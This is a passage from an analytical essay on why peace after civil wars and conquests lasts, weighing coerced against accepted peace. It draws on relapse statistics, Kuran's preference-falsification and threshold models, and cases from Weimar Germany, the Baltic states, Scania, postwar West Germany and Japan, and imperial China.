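| Caplan and Hoeffler | Risk of renewed fighting, relative to victory | 1 | 2.76 (including ceasefires) |

All three studies point in the same direction. But Caplan and Hoeffler's data included only 39 victories, and their result disappeared when they repeated the analysis on the two-thirds of cases for which they had data on ethnic recruitment. It held in another reduced sample, of 178 cases. The victories in Kreutz's data were far less secure than those in Toft's, probably in large part because Kreutz included much smaller conflicts.

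He also pointed to conflicts that people in this debate tend to ignore, those in which fighting died down without a victory, a ceasefire or an agreement. They made up 146 of his 357 cases, or 41%, and only 31% of them stayed quiet for ten years. The main lesson may be that peace is more likely to last when a conflict has a clear ending of any kind.

### Short wars and long ones

Victories and settlements tend to end different kinds of war. In Kreutz's data, victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and peace agreements after almost five years. Many of the victories ended small conflicts such as coup attempts. A failed coup may leave a few dozen officers in prison, whereas five years of war leave refugees, ruined towns and thousands of men who have learned to live by fighting. If war returns more often after peace agreements, the way the war ended may not be the reason.

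Neither Toft nor Caplan and Hoeffler found that a war's length predicted whether it would resume. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because adjusting statistically for length works well only if there are plenty of long wars of both kinds to compare, and Kreutz found only nine victories in conflicts that had lasted five years or more.

Coups can't explain Toft's results, because her threshold of 1,000 deaths a year excludes most coups. The wars in her data that ended in victory lasted five and a half years on average. Those that ended in settlement averaged more than fourteen years, although she counted a resumed war as part of the original, which makes wars with failed settlements look longer.

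The comparison is a poor guide for a mediator. Wars that are negotiated after many years get to that point largely because neither side has been able to win. If the mediators leave, the war will probably continue rather than end in the kind of quick victory that raises the averages. Toft wanted settlements to include some of what makes victories effective, especially reformed armies and police forces that could punish whoever broke the agreement. She didn't advise letting wars run to the end. Barbara Walter, another political scientist, has traced the failure of settlements to the lack of an outside guarantor.

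### Why a victory holds

If peace does last longer after a victory, Wagner's explanation is that the losers can't fight again, which would make the peace closer to full domination. Another explanation, which Toft mentions, is that the losers may come to regard the winner as legitimate because it won, even if they could still get weapons and do damage. That would make it closer to an accepted peace.

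Toft found that war returned after 8 of 48 government victories (17%) but only 2 of 33 rebel victories (6%), which suggests that destroying the enemy's organisation isn't all that matters. She argues that rebels need popular support and capable institutions to win, and can then use both to govern. Caplan and Hoeffler found the reverse. The risk of renewed fighting after a government victory was less than a quarter of the risk after a settlement, while rebel victories were statistically no safer than settlements. Their data included only nine rebel victories, though, so neither result is secure.

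Toft's main example is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels took power in 1986. They gave senior posts to leaders of other parties, absorbed soldiers from the armies they had beaten and set up elected councils down to village level. Toft calls the country remarkably stable since then, but acknowledges the long insurgency of the Lord's Resistance Army in the north. That movement grew up among the Acholi, who had supplied many soldiers to the defeated army. Such a rebellion could be classified as a new war or as the old one starting again. With only two failures out of 33, reclassifying one case would raise the failure rate after rebel victories from 6% to 9%.

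Kreutz's findings also fit poorly with Wagner's argument. After a victory, peace was about as stable when the losers kept a militia as when they disbanded, although Kreutz warned more generally that armed groups left in place can restart a war. New rebel movements were more common after victories than after peace agreements. Victory may destroy the enemy's organisation without removing the reasons people joined it, so some of them later build another.

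Sharing power with the losers seems to help the winners keep the peace. When former rebels joined the government after a military defeat, peace lasted at least five years in 22 of 30 cases. The rate was almost the same after peace agreements, at 18 of 24. Ohmura (2011), in *Termination and Recurrence of Civil War*, found that the most durable peace after the civil wars of 1944 to 1999 came from military victory combined with power-sharing or peacekeeping. This suggests that military victory alone is not enough to produce the most durable peace.

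The evidence that power-sharing keeps the peace is weaker than it looks, however, because winners choose when to share power. They may bring in opponents they don't fear and shut out the ones most likely to rebel. Power-sharing would then seem to have produced a peace that was likely anyway.

Findings also differ on whether peacekeeping helps settlements last. Hirotaka Ohmura found that settlements were not linked to lasting peace even with peacekeepers or power-sharing. In Caplan and Hoeffler's data, from a later period, the risk of renewed fighting was 167% higher after settlements without a United Nations mission than after victories, but about 44% lower after settlements with one. If this is correct, peacekeepers can offset the advantage of victory while leaving both sides in existence. But the result rests on only 20 missions, and Caplan and Hoeffler warn that the United Nations may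 send troops to easier cases.

### Killing that doesn't count as war

A government's massacre of people who can't fight back doesn't count as a war in these studies. Toft included a conflict only if the stronger side suffered at least 5% of the deaths, in order to exclude massacres and genocides. Caplan and Hoeffler's study uses data that cover only conflicts with organised armed opposition.

In 1972 Burundi's army, which Tutsi officers controlled, answered a Hutu uprising by killing between 100,000 and 300,000 people, most of them Hutu. Caplan and Hoeffler point out that the data don't record these purges as an armed conflict. The conflict appears in 1965 and not again until 1991, so one of the worst mass killings of the period falls within a quarter-century that the data count as free of war. The killings came too early to affect Caplan and Hoeffler's own analysis, which begins in 1990.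 They note that the data also omit the 2006 violence in East Timor, which drove 150,000 people from their homes and which observers widely regard as a failure of the peace.

The definitions are reasonable for most purposes, because war and massacre have different causes, but they can mislead when someone uses the figures to argue that victory is good for peace. The more completely a winner can overpower the losers, the less likely any later violence against them is to count as war, and the better the peace will look. Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC would count as a complete success by this measure.

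Political freedom gives some idea of what life was like after these wars. Toft used a scale from −10 for the most authoritarian governments to 10 for the most democratic. In the decades after a government victory, countries became one or two points more authoritarian than when the war began. After rebel victories they became less authoritarian, by more than two points after twenty years. After settlements, scores rose by nearly five points at first, but after twenty years the average country was about six points below its starting level. These are averages over small groups of countries, and they measure how a whole country was governed, not how the winners treated the losers.

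### Losers who stay quiet

A war restarts only if the losers are both willing and able to fight, so relapse rates alone don't show which of the two was missing where peace held. A rate of 12% could mean that every defeated group wanted another war but only 12% were capable of starting one, in which case the peace was almost entirely coerced or dominated. It could also mean that every group was capable but only 12% wanted to, in which case the peace was mostly accepted.

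Following the losers for longer gives only limited evidence of whether they have accepted the peace. Toft treated a war as over after five years without violence, and Kreutz after ten. Hungary's coerced peace after 1956 would have passed both tests. Sri Lanka's government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009, and the war has not returned. But Tamil politicians have continued to ask for regional autonomy and for the truth about people who disappeared, and the absence of fighting doesn't show what their supporters would do if they had an army again.

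A war that restarts is more informative. If the defeated side takes up arms again, it did not accept the terms, and it had kept or rebuilt some capacity to resist. In Kreutz's data, 39% of victories were followed by renewed fighting within ten years. Some of those cases may involve new groups with new complaints, but the figure is high enough to suggest that military victory often falls well short of full domination.

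## What keeps a grievance dormant, and what revives it?

A people can put up with a hated government for decades and then overthrow it within weeks. Until then, a coerced peace may look like an accepted one, because anyone who hates the terms has reason to hide it. The weaker side may hold back because it expects to lose, because losing would do it great harm, or because each person is waiting for others to move first. If any of these changes, a revolt can follow even if nobody has become angrier.

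### Public loyalty and private opinion

The political scientist James C. Scott spent much of his career studying how peasants, slaves and serfs deal with people who have power over them. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), an essay on his book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, explains his term *public transcript*, which means "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". The *hidden transcript* is what subordinates say when their superiors can't hear them. A tenant may bow to his landlord and later mock him in the tavern.

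Scott focused on relationships in which one side has far more power, because he expected subordinates to hide the most there. He wrote, "The more menacing the power, the thicker the mask" (quoted in the book notes *Thought Provokers*). If he was right, outward loyalty is least informative where the imbalance of power is greatest.

People who are too afraid to rebel may still resist in small ways. In the Malaysian rice village where James C. Scott lived in the late 1970s, poor villagers stole grain, worked slowly and pretended not to understand instructions. According to the introduction to *Interview with James C Scott* (2020), Scott holds that such everyday resistance is a large part of why states control their societies less fully than they intend.

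When people won't speak freely, petty theft and slow work are some evidence of a grievance, but employees who like their employer also steal and slack off. If we treat all deference as pretense and all theft as protest, nothing people do could count as acceptance. The "hidden transcript", which is what people say out of the hearing of those with power over them, is good evidence of a dormant grievance only if someone has recorded it, in diaries, songs or accounts of private conversations.

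### Why revolts come as a surprise

The subordinates Scott described often know what their neighbours think, because they complain to each other. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), deals with people who hide their opinions even from their neighbours. Kuran called this *preference falsification*. He defined a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. In public, they weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. Kuran left out what they would gain from a change of government, because one person hardly affects the outcome and would live under the new government whether or not they had supported it.

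Joining the opposition becomes more attractive as the opposition grows, so each person has a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must already be protesting before they will join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had used the same idea to explain riots. His "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while respectable citizens may wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd is rioting.

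Suppose five villagers all privately want their ruler gone. The table shows how many others each of them needs to see protesting.

| Village | The five thresholds | How many end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In village A, each of the five villagers will protest only if someone else goes first, so nobody does. Village B is the same, except that the police have stopped arresting lone protesters, so the boldest villager is now willing to protest alone. She goes out, a neighbour sees her and joins, a third villager sees the two of them and joins, and soon all five are in the street. In village C, one person is slightly more cautious than in village B, so the boldest villager protests alone. Village D has more people who would join early than village B, but it stays quiet because nobody will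 go first.

A false rumour could also start the revolt in village A. If everyone hears that somebody else is protesting, the two villagers who need one companion will both go out, and the other three will follow. Kuran measured a society's *revolutionary potential* by how much the opposition would grow in a revolt, minus how much people's estimate of its size must rise to start the revolt. In village A, the opposition would grow from 0% to 100% once people believed it was 20%, so the potential is 0.8 out of a possible 1, although nobody is protesting.

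Kuran's main case was Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would probably survive. Lenin made a similar mistake in early 1917, when he predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied the same explanation to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

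The model explains why revolts are hard to foresee, but for the same reason it can't predict where the next one will happen. Nobody can measure thresholds beforehand, and after a sudden revolt it is easy to suppose they must have been low. Testimony doesn't solve the problem, because once a new government is handing out rewards, people who were content with the old one have a motive to say they always hated it.

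### When a revolt is worth the risk

A defeated state, or a movement whose leaders can decide for it, doesn't have to wait for thousands of separate people to make up their minds. It can ask whether a revolt is worth the risk. If it succeeds with probability *p*, brings a gain *G* when it succeeds and a loss *L* when it fails, all compared with staying quiet, then revolt is worthwhile on average when

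*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

So the chance of success, *p*, must be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the loss from failure. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the weaker side needs a better than 90% chance of success. If the ruler weakens and can no longer punish failure so severely, the loss may fall to 10, and a chance just above 50% is enough, even though the terms are no worse and the weaker side wants to be rid of them just as much as before.

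A weakened ruler is usually also less likely to win, so *p* tends to rise just as the required chance falls. Kuran cites Plato's claim that revolutions happen only when internal quarrels or defeat in war have weakened the ruling class. He also cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed in 1987 that terribly inefficient governments such as those of Albania and North Korea survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, but the Kim family still rules North Korea.

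Rulers can also make revolt less attractive by offering the weaker side better terms. Suppose a successful revolt would gain the weaker side 10 and a failed one would lose it 10. Revolt is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 50%. Concessions that halve the gain to 5 raise that threshold to 67%. But late concessions may persuade people that the ruler is losing. As demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah of Iran abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers. Kuran doubts that any promise could have saved the Shah by then, because nobody would have believed that he had suddenly adopted Khomeini's programme.

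### How small yearly risks add up

People can hold a grievance through many years when revolt would be hopeless and still end the peace in a single favourable year. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of an *opening*, a moment when revolt is worth the risk. The chance of a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one in a century falls to about 10%. A ruler who relies on coercion therefore has to keep the yearly risk very low for a very long time.

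This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year doesn't affect the next. Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, give some idea of how realistic that is. They counted 122 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, or 1.85 per hundred country-years, and found no clear trend in the number of new wars a year. But the rate was highest after upheavals in the international system, at 3.7 per hundred in the late 1940s and again above average in the 1990s.

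Openings also tend to come at the same time. A ruler with ten provinces, each with an independent 1% yearly chance of an opening, should expect one about every ten years. If all ten fear the same army, the ruler may face none for a century and then ten at once. Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania all began to abandon communist rule in 1989, after Moscow stopped supporting it.

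The average risk can also be misleading. Suppose half of all coerced peaces have a 2% yearly chance of an opening and half have none. The average is still 1%, but after a century only 43% will have had an opening, compared with 63% if every peace had faced a 1% risk. A peace that has lasted for centuries may therefore belong to the safer group, or it may have been lucky.

### Grievance or opportunity?

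Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin compared countries with similar incomes and found that civil wars were no more common in those that discriminated against minorities or denied people political rights. Dictatorships were no more prone to civil war than democracies, and ethnically diverse countries were no more prone than homogeneous ones. These findings are evidence against the idea that grievances cause revolts.

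Poverty predicted civil war far better than ethnic diversity did. A rich but ethnically diverse country had about a 5% chance of a new civil war within five years, whereas a poor but fairly homogeneous one had nearly an 18% chance. Fearon and Laitin think this is mainly because poor states have weak armies, police forces and local governments. They argue that grievances, even if they motivate rebels, are too common to explain why war breaks out in one country rather than another.

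A civil war also needs few people. Rebel forces often number in the hundreds or low thousands, and they survive by hiding, which is easier in mountains and where the government knows little about its villages. They don't need the villagers' support if the villagers are too frightened to report them. So neither quiet nor rebellion proves what most of the population thinks of the peace.

Collier and Hoeffler (2004) also tested whether grievance or opportunity better explains civil war, using data on wars from 1960 to 1999 in *Greed and grievance in civil war*. Economic conditions explained considerably more than political and social ones, which explained little. Collier and Hoeffler acknowledged that economic conditions could reflect some grievances as well as opportunities. A young man with no job may join the rebels because he has little to lose or because he blames the government.

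Asking the two sides wouldn't establish why they are fighting, since each gives explanations that suit itself. Collier (2009) preferred statistics because he found public discussion of civil war "hopelessly contaminated by advocacy". But Fearon and Laitin pointed out that an earlier version of Collier and Hoeffler's analysis left out about 34 of its 79 wars because economic data were missing, mostly for the poor and war-torn countries that matter most.

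The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman and his co-authors argued that researchers had been measuring grievance badly. The usual index of ethnic diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. If one group makes up 80% of a country and another makes up 20%, the index is 0.32, whether the minority holds a fifth of the cabinet posts or is legally barred from office. A measure of inequality between individuals has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether the poor all belong to the same ethnic group.

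In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min compared ethnic groups instead of whole countries. Groups that their governments excluded from power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had lost power recently. Larger groups and groups with a history of conflict were also more likely to rebel. The following year, Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch found that in very unequal countries, both the richest and the poorest groups fought more often than groups of near-average wealth.

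These results suggest that grievance matters, although governments may exclude the groups they already expect to rebel. A group that recently lost power may also have the means to fight as well as a grievance. The officers whom the American occupation dismissed from Iraq's army in 2003 lost their jobs and status, but they kept their training, contacts and often their weapons.

The revolt condition is consistent with both views. Exclusion and inequality increase what a group could gain by rebelling, while weak policing and mountains raise its chance of success and reduce what it would lose by failing. Grievance seems more useful for identifying which groups might rebel, and opportunity for explaining when they do.

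### Germany, 1919 to 1939

The Treaty of Versailles took about an eighth of Germany's territory and a tenth of its population. It capped the army at 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. In June 1919 General Wilhelm Groener told the government that Germany could not win if it went on fighting, and the German parliament voted 237 to 138 to sign.

German politicians of every major party openly denounced the Treaty of Versailles, so preference falsification (people hiding their real views in public) explains little about this grievance. Germany did hide its military preparations. From the mid-1920s, its army trained pilots and later tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union, and it treated its 100,000 men as the core of a larger future force.

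At first, Germany suffered for defying the peace terms. When it fell behind on its reparations in 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The German government paid workers there to strike but gave up within nine months as the currency collapsed. Over the next decade the Allies lost the will to enforce the terms. Their arms inspectors left in 1927 and their last occupation troops in 1930, and in 1932 they agreed to give up nearly all remaining reparations.

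Hitler then broke the treaty in steps. He announced conscription in March 1935, and three months later Britain signed an agreement that let him build a navy 35% the size of its own. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised, although his generals feared that the much stronger French army would drive them out. France did not respond with force. Each breach that went unpunished made the next look less dangerous and left Germany better armed for it. By the time Britain and France went to war over Poland in 1939, Germany was strong enough to defeat France within a year.

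Mass unemployment probably did more to raise the Nazi vote than the Treaty of Versailles, whose harshness many people have blamed for the Second World War. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while the treaty's terms were getting lighter. A milder treaty might have cost Hitler supporters, but it would not have satisfied him, because he wanted far more than Versailles had taken away. The Czech lands he occupied in March 1939, for example, had not belonged to Germany in 1914.

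The military terms of the Treaty of Versailles depended on an imbalance that was unlikely to last. France had about 40 million people and Germany more than 60 million, so France needed allies to enforce them. The United States Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and Britain soon wanted to revise it. The treaty left Germany with a strong grievance and the industry, population and government it needed to rearm.

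### The Baltic states, 1940 to 1991

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were much weaker after the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, because they lost their armies and independent governments. Soviet troops returned in 1944 after a period of German occupation, and partisans fought them from the forests until the early 1950s. About 20,000 partisans died in Lithuania alone. In March 1949 the Soviet authorities deported about 90,000 people from the three countries in a few days, many of them families accused of helping the partisans.

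Three decades of relative quiet followed. In August 1979, 45 people signed a dissident appeal for Baltic independence. On the same date ten years later, perhaps two million people, out of a combined population of about eight million, joined hands in a chain from Tallinn to Vilnius.

Protesting had become less risky by the summer of 1987. Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship and released political prisoners, and that summer the police let small demonstrations in Riga and Tallinn go ahead. Larger crowds followed in 1988, much as they would in Kuran's model. The Baltic peoples also still had institutions through which they could organise. The Soviet system gave each republic its own parliament, and although Moscow had controlled these parliaments for decades, Lithuania's declared independence in March 1990.

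Moscow cut off most of Lithuania's oil and gas, and in January 1991 its troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius, but it stopped short of crushing the independence movement. In August some of Gorbachev's colleagues tried to overthrow him and failed, and within weeks the Soviet government recognised all three Baltic states. They held less than 3% of the Soviet population and could not have won a war, but they gained independence because the Soviet government was falling apart.

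In February and March 1991, about three-quarters of voters in Latvia, 78% in Estonia and more than 90% in Lithuania voted for independence. Ethnic Latvians were only about half of Latvia's population, so some Russian speakers there must have supported it too.

These ballots come close to measuring private preferences as Kuran defined them, but only for 1991. By then the voters had heard three years of open debate about the annexation and watched the Soviet economy fail. In 1975, some of them may well have been resigned to Soviet rule or even content with it. The partisan war and the ballots are strong evidence that many people rejected Soviet rule at the start and most rejected it at the end.

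### When grievances fade

The best test of whether a grievance has faded is whether people pass up a chance to act on it. The people of Scania, now the southern tip of Sweden, had two such chances a generation apart. Denmark gave up the province to Sweden in 1658. The first chance came in 1676, when a Danish army landed there. Many Scanians welcomed it, and peasant bands attacked Swedish troops and supply lines. Sweden won after three years and punished the rebels brutally. In 1678 the king ordered his soldiers to burn every farm in the parish of Örkened and kill all the men who could carry weapons.

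In 1709 Sweden lost its main army to Russia at Poltava, and the Danes landed again within months. This time few Scanians joined them, and the invaders left after a defeat at Helsingborg in 1710. Fear may explain some of this, since older people remembered Örkened. But when Scanian farmhands rioted against the government in 1811, they were protesting conscription, not Swedish rule.

Between the two invasions, Sweden replaced Danish law and church services with its own, and a university at Lund trained the local clergy. Sweden also admitted Scanians to its parliament and offices. They therefore avoided the exclusion that Cederman and his co-authors linked to rebellion, although they had to become Swedish to do so. Their children had less to gain from Danish rule than they did. Some peoples have come to accept a victor's terms sooner, as most West Germans and Japanese did after 1945.

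Time alone doesn't explain the difference. Only 33 years separated the two Danish landings, while Baltic demands for independence revived after almost fifty years. People in the Baltic states could still remember independence, many families had lost relatives to deportation, and the arrival of hundreds of thousands of Russian speakers made Estonians and Latvians fear becoming minorities at home.

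A peace can last much longer if the grievance fades. Suppose the yearly chance of a revolt starts at 1% but shrinks by a twentieth of its value each year, as fewer people care enough to act. The chance that a revolt ever happens is then about 18%. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, a revolt is almost certain eventually.

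## Can persuasion or shared prosperity turn submission into acceptance?

Sweden won over the Scanians partly by giving them a share in the state and partly by teaching their children to be Swedish. Other strong powers have tried the same two approaches. They use trade, aid and protection to give the weaker side more to lose by fighting, or they try to persuade it that the terms are fair. Either approach can produce real acceptance, but it can also be a method of control.

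### Protection in return for obedience

The political scientist David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), treats inequality between states as a bargain in which the dominant state provides order and security and the subordinate state complies with its wishes. Colonies and modern alliances differ in how much sovereignty the weaker state gives up. Lake assessed how subordinate other countries were to the United States by looking at American military bases, exchange-rate links and dependence on American trade.

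In an earlier article, Lake found that subordinate states spend significantly less of their national income on defence than other states do. He concluded that they trade some sovereignty for protection. A government that feared its patron would presumably want more weapons, so the finding is some evidence of trust. But a government with no hope of fighting its patron might also spend less. Whatever the motive, a country that stops arming loses some of its capacity to resist.

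In the bargaining model, trade gives both sides more to lose from war. In the first unequal example, both sides would accept any deal that gave the stronger side between 0.90 and 0.98 of the prize. Suppose a war would also end trade between them worth 0.01 to the stronger side and 0.03 to the weaker. The bargaining range now runs from 0.89 to 1. Peace is safer because the range is wider, but the weaker side would now give up its entire share of the prize to keep the trade.

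### Trade as a weapon

The economist Albert Hirschman explored this danger in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how governments can use trade as an instrument of power. Barry Eichengreen (2026) explains Hirschman's "influence effect", in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. By 1938, for example, Bulgaria sold more than half of its exports to Germany, but those sales made up less than 2% of German imports, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

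Historians disagree about how much of this dependence the Nazis created. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used German foreign exchange records from 1938 to 1940 and found that trade policy alone had a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the adjusted pattern looked much like the one in 1913. This weakens the claim that Germany exploited its neighbours through a deliberate trade strategy, although a small country that relies on one customer is vulnerable whatever the cause.

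Lake and Hirschman can both be right about the same country, because trade may make a weak country richer and give it a good reason to keep the peace while also making later demands harder to refuse. Prosperity alone doesn't remove a grievance, and people who are only being paid to keep quiet may revolt when the payments stop.

### Turning force into right

Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the strongest can't always remain master "unless he transforms strength into right, and obedience into duty". He denied that strength could do this on its own. If force created a right to rule, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and disobedience would become legitimate as soon as people could get away with it. A traveller gives his purse to a brigand with a pistol, but he has no duty to do so if he can hide it. A conquered people likewise owes its master only the obedience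 he can compel, and Rousseau thought the two remained at war even after making an agreement.

Rousseau's argument is mainly about duty, but it also implies that rule by force is insecure. He gave a reason to doubt this himself when he wrote that slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire of escaping from them". If that is true, a master could be secure without any right to rule.

In *Power*, first published in 1974, Steven Lukes (2021) argued that the powerful may prevent people from having grievances at all by shaping what they want and which alternatives they can imagine. Anyone who treats the absence of grievances as proof of consent assumes that this never happens.

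Lukes took his main example from the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had equally polluted air and similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against the pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962. For years the company hardly had to intervene, because its reputation kept the subject out of local politics. Lukes thought it safe to assume that the residents would rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air didn't cost them their jobs. That condition matters because residents who kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs were under ordinary economic pressure, and nobody had changed what they wanted.

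In a short encyclopedia article, Lukes (2012) discusses two rival explanations of why people submit quietly. James C. Scott thought that subordinates mostly pretend. The philosopher Jon Elster described "adaptive preferences", which people form when they adjust their wishes to what seems possible, whether or not the powerful encourage them to. The difference matters most when a ruler weakens. People who were pretending will act as soon as it is safe, and people who had lowered their hopes may raise them again. But people whose beliefs the ruler has shaped may defend him.

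An accepted peace can therefore still rest on manipulation, and such a peace might last very well.

### A test of acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that acceptance of a ruler's claims shouldn't count if the ruler's own coercive power produced it. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that this excludes too much. Some citizens may accept their government because its power over other people is part of their own identity. State power produces their acceptance, but the state hasn't coerced them. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, interprets Williams's question as whether people would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. Nobody can observe that directly while the force is there.

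Lukes suggested looking at what people do when a ruler's power weakens, or when they get a chance to escape a low position. He pointed out that low castes in India frequently took up Brahmin customs to raise their status, although the caste system forbade it in theory, and that many Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism. This behavior counts against the assumption, often made by outsiders, that the lower castes accepted the system. Such evidence is good where it exists, but it may come generations too late to help the people concerned.

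A more practical test is to ask under what conditions people accept the terms now:

- Can they get information that the stronger side doesn't control?
- Can they organise, including against the existing terms?
- Can they refuse a demand without punishment?

Outside information makes manipulation harder. Freedom to organise lets people who want a change find each other. If refusing is safe, fear is a less likely reason for agreeing. People who have all three and still keep the terms have probably accepted them. If any of the three is missing, they may still be content, but an observer has much less reason to believe it. Rousseau thought parents could not give away their children's liberty, so he would have wanted this test repeated for each generation.

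It is often hard to tell whether a patron is punishing a country or ending a favour. If the country expels the patron's troops and the patron stops defending it, the patron has only ended the exchange that Lake described. But if the country has built its industry around the patron's fuel and the patron cuts off the supply over an unrelated quarrel, the patron is using the kind of power that worried Hirschman.

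The weaker side can pass this test of acceptance only if it keeps some ability to resist, so a ruler who dominates it completely loses the best way to find out whether anyone accepts his rule.

### West Germany and Japan after 1945

Both of these peaces began with force rather than persuasion. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 after the Allies had bombed most of their large cities, and the occupiers disbanded both armies. In American surveys of Germans between 1945 and 1947, about half of those questioned still said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out.

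West German opinion changed as the economy recovered. The Allies at first dismantled German factories, but from 1948 West Germany received about $1.4 billion under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Its economy grew by around 8% a year in the 1950s. In 1951 pollsters asked West Germans when in that century their country had been best off. 2% chose the present, while 42% chose the Nazi years before the war. By 1963 more than 60% chose the present.

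West Germans had by then recovered much of their capacity to resist. Their army, founded in 1955, grew to almost 500,000 men, though under NATO command and without nuclear weapons of its own. They could withhold their help against the Soviet Union, which the United States badly wanted. They also had a free press and could organise, within limits. The constitutional court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, but refugees from the lost eastern territories were free to found a party of their own. It won 5.9% of the vote in 1953 and dropped out of parliament four years later.

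Refusing American demands was also fairly safe. When France told American troops to leave in 1966, they left. Hungary had tried to leave the Soviet alliance ten years earlier, and the Soviet army invaded. The political scientist John Ikenberry attributes much of the difference to American self-restraint.

West Germany's loyalty could have come from fear of the Soviet Union as easily as from contentment. But Germany kept the arrangement after that danger had faded. It reunified in 1990, arranged for the Soviet troops in the east to leave by 1994, and let American troops stay. It also confirmed by treaty the loss of about a quarter of its 1937 territory. The wartime Allies had made this a condition of reunification, so the choice was not entirely free, but no German government has tried to reopen the question since.

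East Germans had suffered the same defeat, and their government praised the Soviet Union for forty years. About 2.7 million people left before the Berlin Wall closed the main way out in 1961, and in the free election of March 1990 the former ruling party won 16% of the vote. Defeat and propaganda were evidently not enough to produce acceptance. The comparison can't show whether freedom or prosperity made the difference in West Germany, because East Germany had less of both.

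Japan's case is more mixed. American officials drafted its constitution in about a week in February 1946, including the article that renounces war, and their censors suppressed criticism of the occupation until 1949. By the standard Williams proposed, Japan's early acceptance of the constitution would hardly count. Yet many Japanese came to value the article renouncing war, and Japan has never amended the constitution, even after regaining its independence in 1952, although the party that has governed for most of the time since 1955 has wanted to.

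The Japanese were less happy with the military alliance. In 1960 hundreds of thousands of people protested against a revised security treaty, and the prime minister resigned after forcing it through. His party then won a large majority in November. That vote isn't clear evidence of acceptance, because voters didn't know that the CIA was paying some of the people who defended the treaty. The American government admitted in 2006 that the CIA had secretly supported pro-American conservative politicians in those years.

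Since 1970 Japan has been able to end its security treaty with the United States by giving a year's notice, but it has kept the treaty. Its neighbours include China, North Korea and Russia, and its economy grew rich under American protection. Okinawa has had less choice. It has 0.6% of Japan's land but about 70% of the land that American forces use exclusively. In a 2019 referendum, 72% of its voters opposed construction work for a new base, and the national government went ahead. A country can accept a peace even when some of its people have rejected the terms they live under.

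### China and its tributaries

For centuries the rulers of Korea and Vietnam sent tribute missions to the Chinese emperor, who recognised them as kings in return. The political scientist David Kang argues that this system kept the peace. It combined formal hierarchy with considerable informal autonomy, he explains in Rorotoko's *East Asia Before the West* (2011). He counts only two wars between China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841 in *The Puzzle*, the opening chapter of his book. China fought constantly with the nomadic peoples on its other frontiers, who didn't share the four states' Confucian culture.

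Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, disputes both Kang's count of wars and his explanation for why there were so few. She adds the Chinese invasion of Vietnam in 1788, which Kang mentions but leaves off his list, perhaps because the sources disagree about its size. Chinese records put the force at 8,000 men, and Vietnamese records put it at 200,000. Her addition brings the total to three wars in 474 years, which is still very few. Her stronger objection is that a shared culture, which hardly changed, can't explain why China attacked in some years and not in others.

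In Hui's view, China left Vietnam and Korea alone because its attempts to retake them kept failing. Chinese dynasties ruled northern Vietnam for much of the first millennium. After it became independent in the tenth century, the Song and the Mongols both invaded it but failed to keep it. The Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407, faced constant rebellions and withdrew its remaining 86,000 soldiers after a guerrilla war that lasted until 1427. Each dynasty learned that a distant war could empty the treasury and set off revolts at home, and a long peace followed each lesson.

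Kang had anticipated this argument. He reasoned that if China had wanted Vietnam but lacked the power to take it, officials at court would have argued that conquest was futile. Hui replies that they did. The first Ming emperor warned his successors against coveting military glory, and the court that abandoned Vietnam cited Vietnam's history as a liability. She also points to Yunnan, a neighbouring region that Mongol armies conquered in 1253. It had no surviving state to lead resistance, and the Ming sent millions of settlers there and made it permanently Chinese. Confucian culture may have protected Vietnam in a way Kang did not stress, by giving it the centralised administration and army it used against China.

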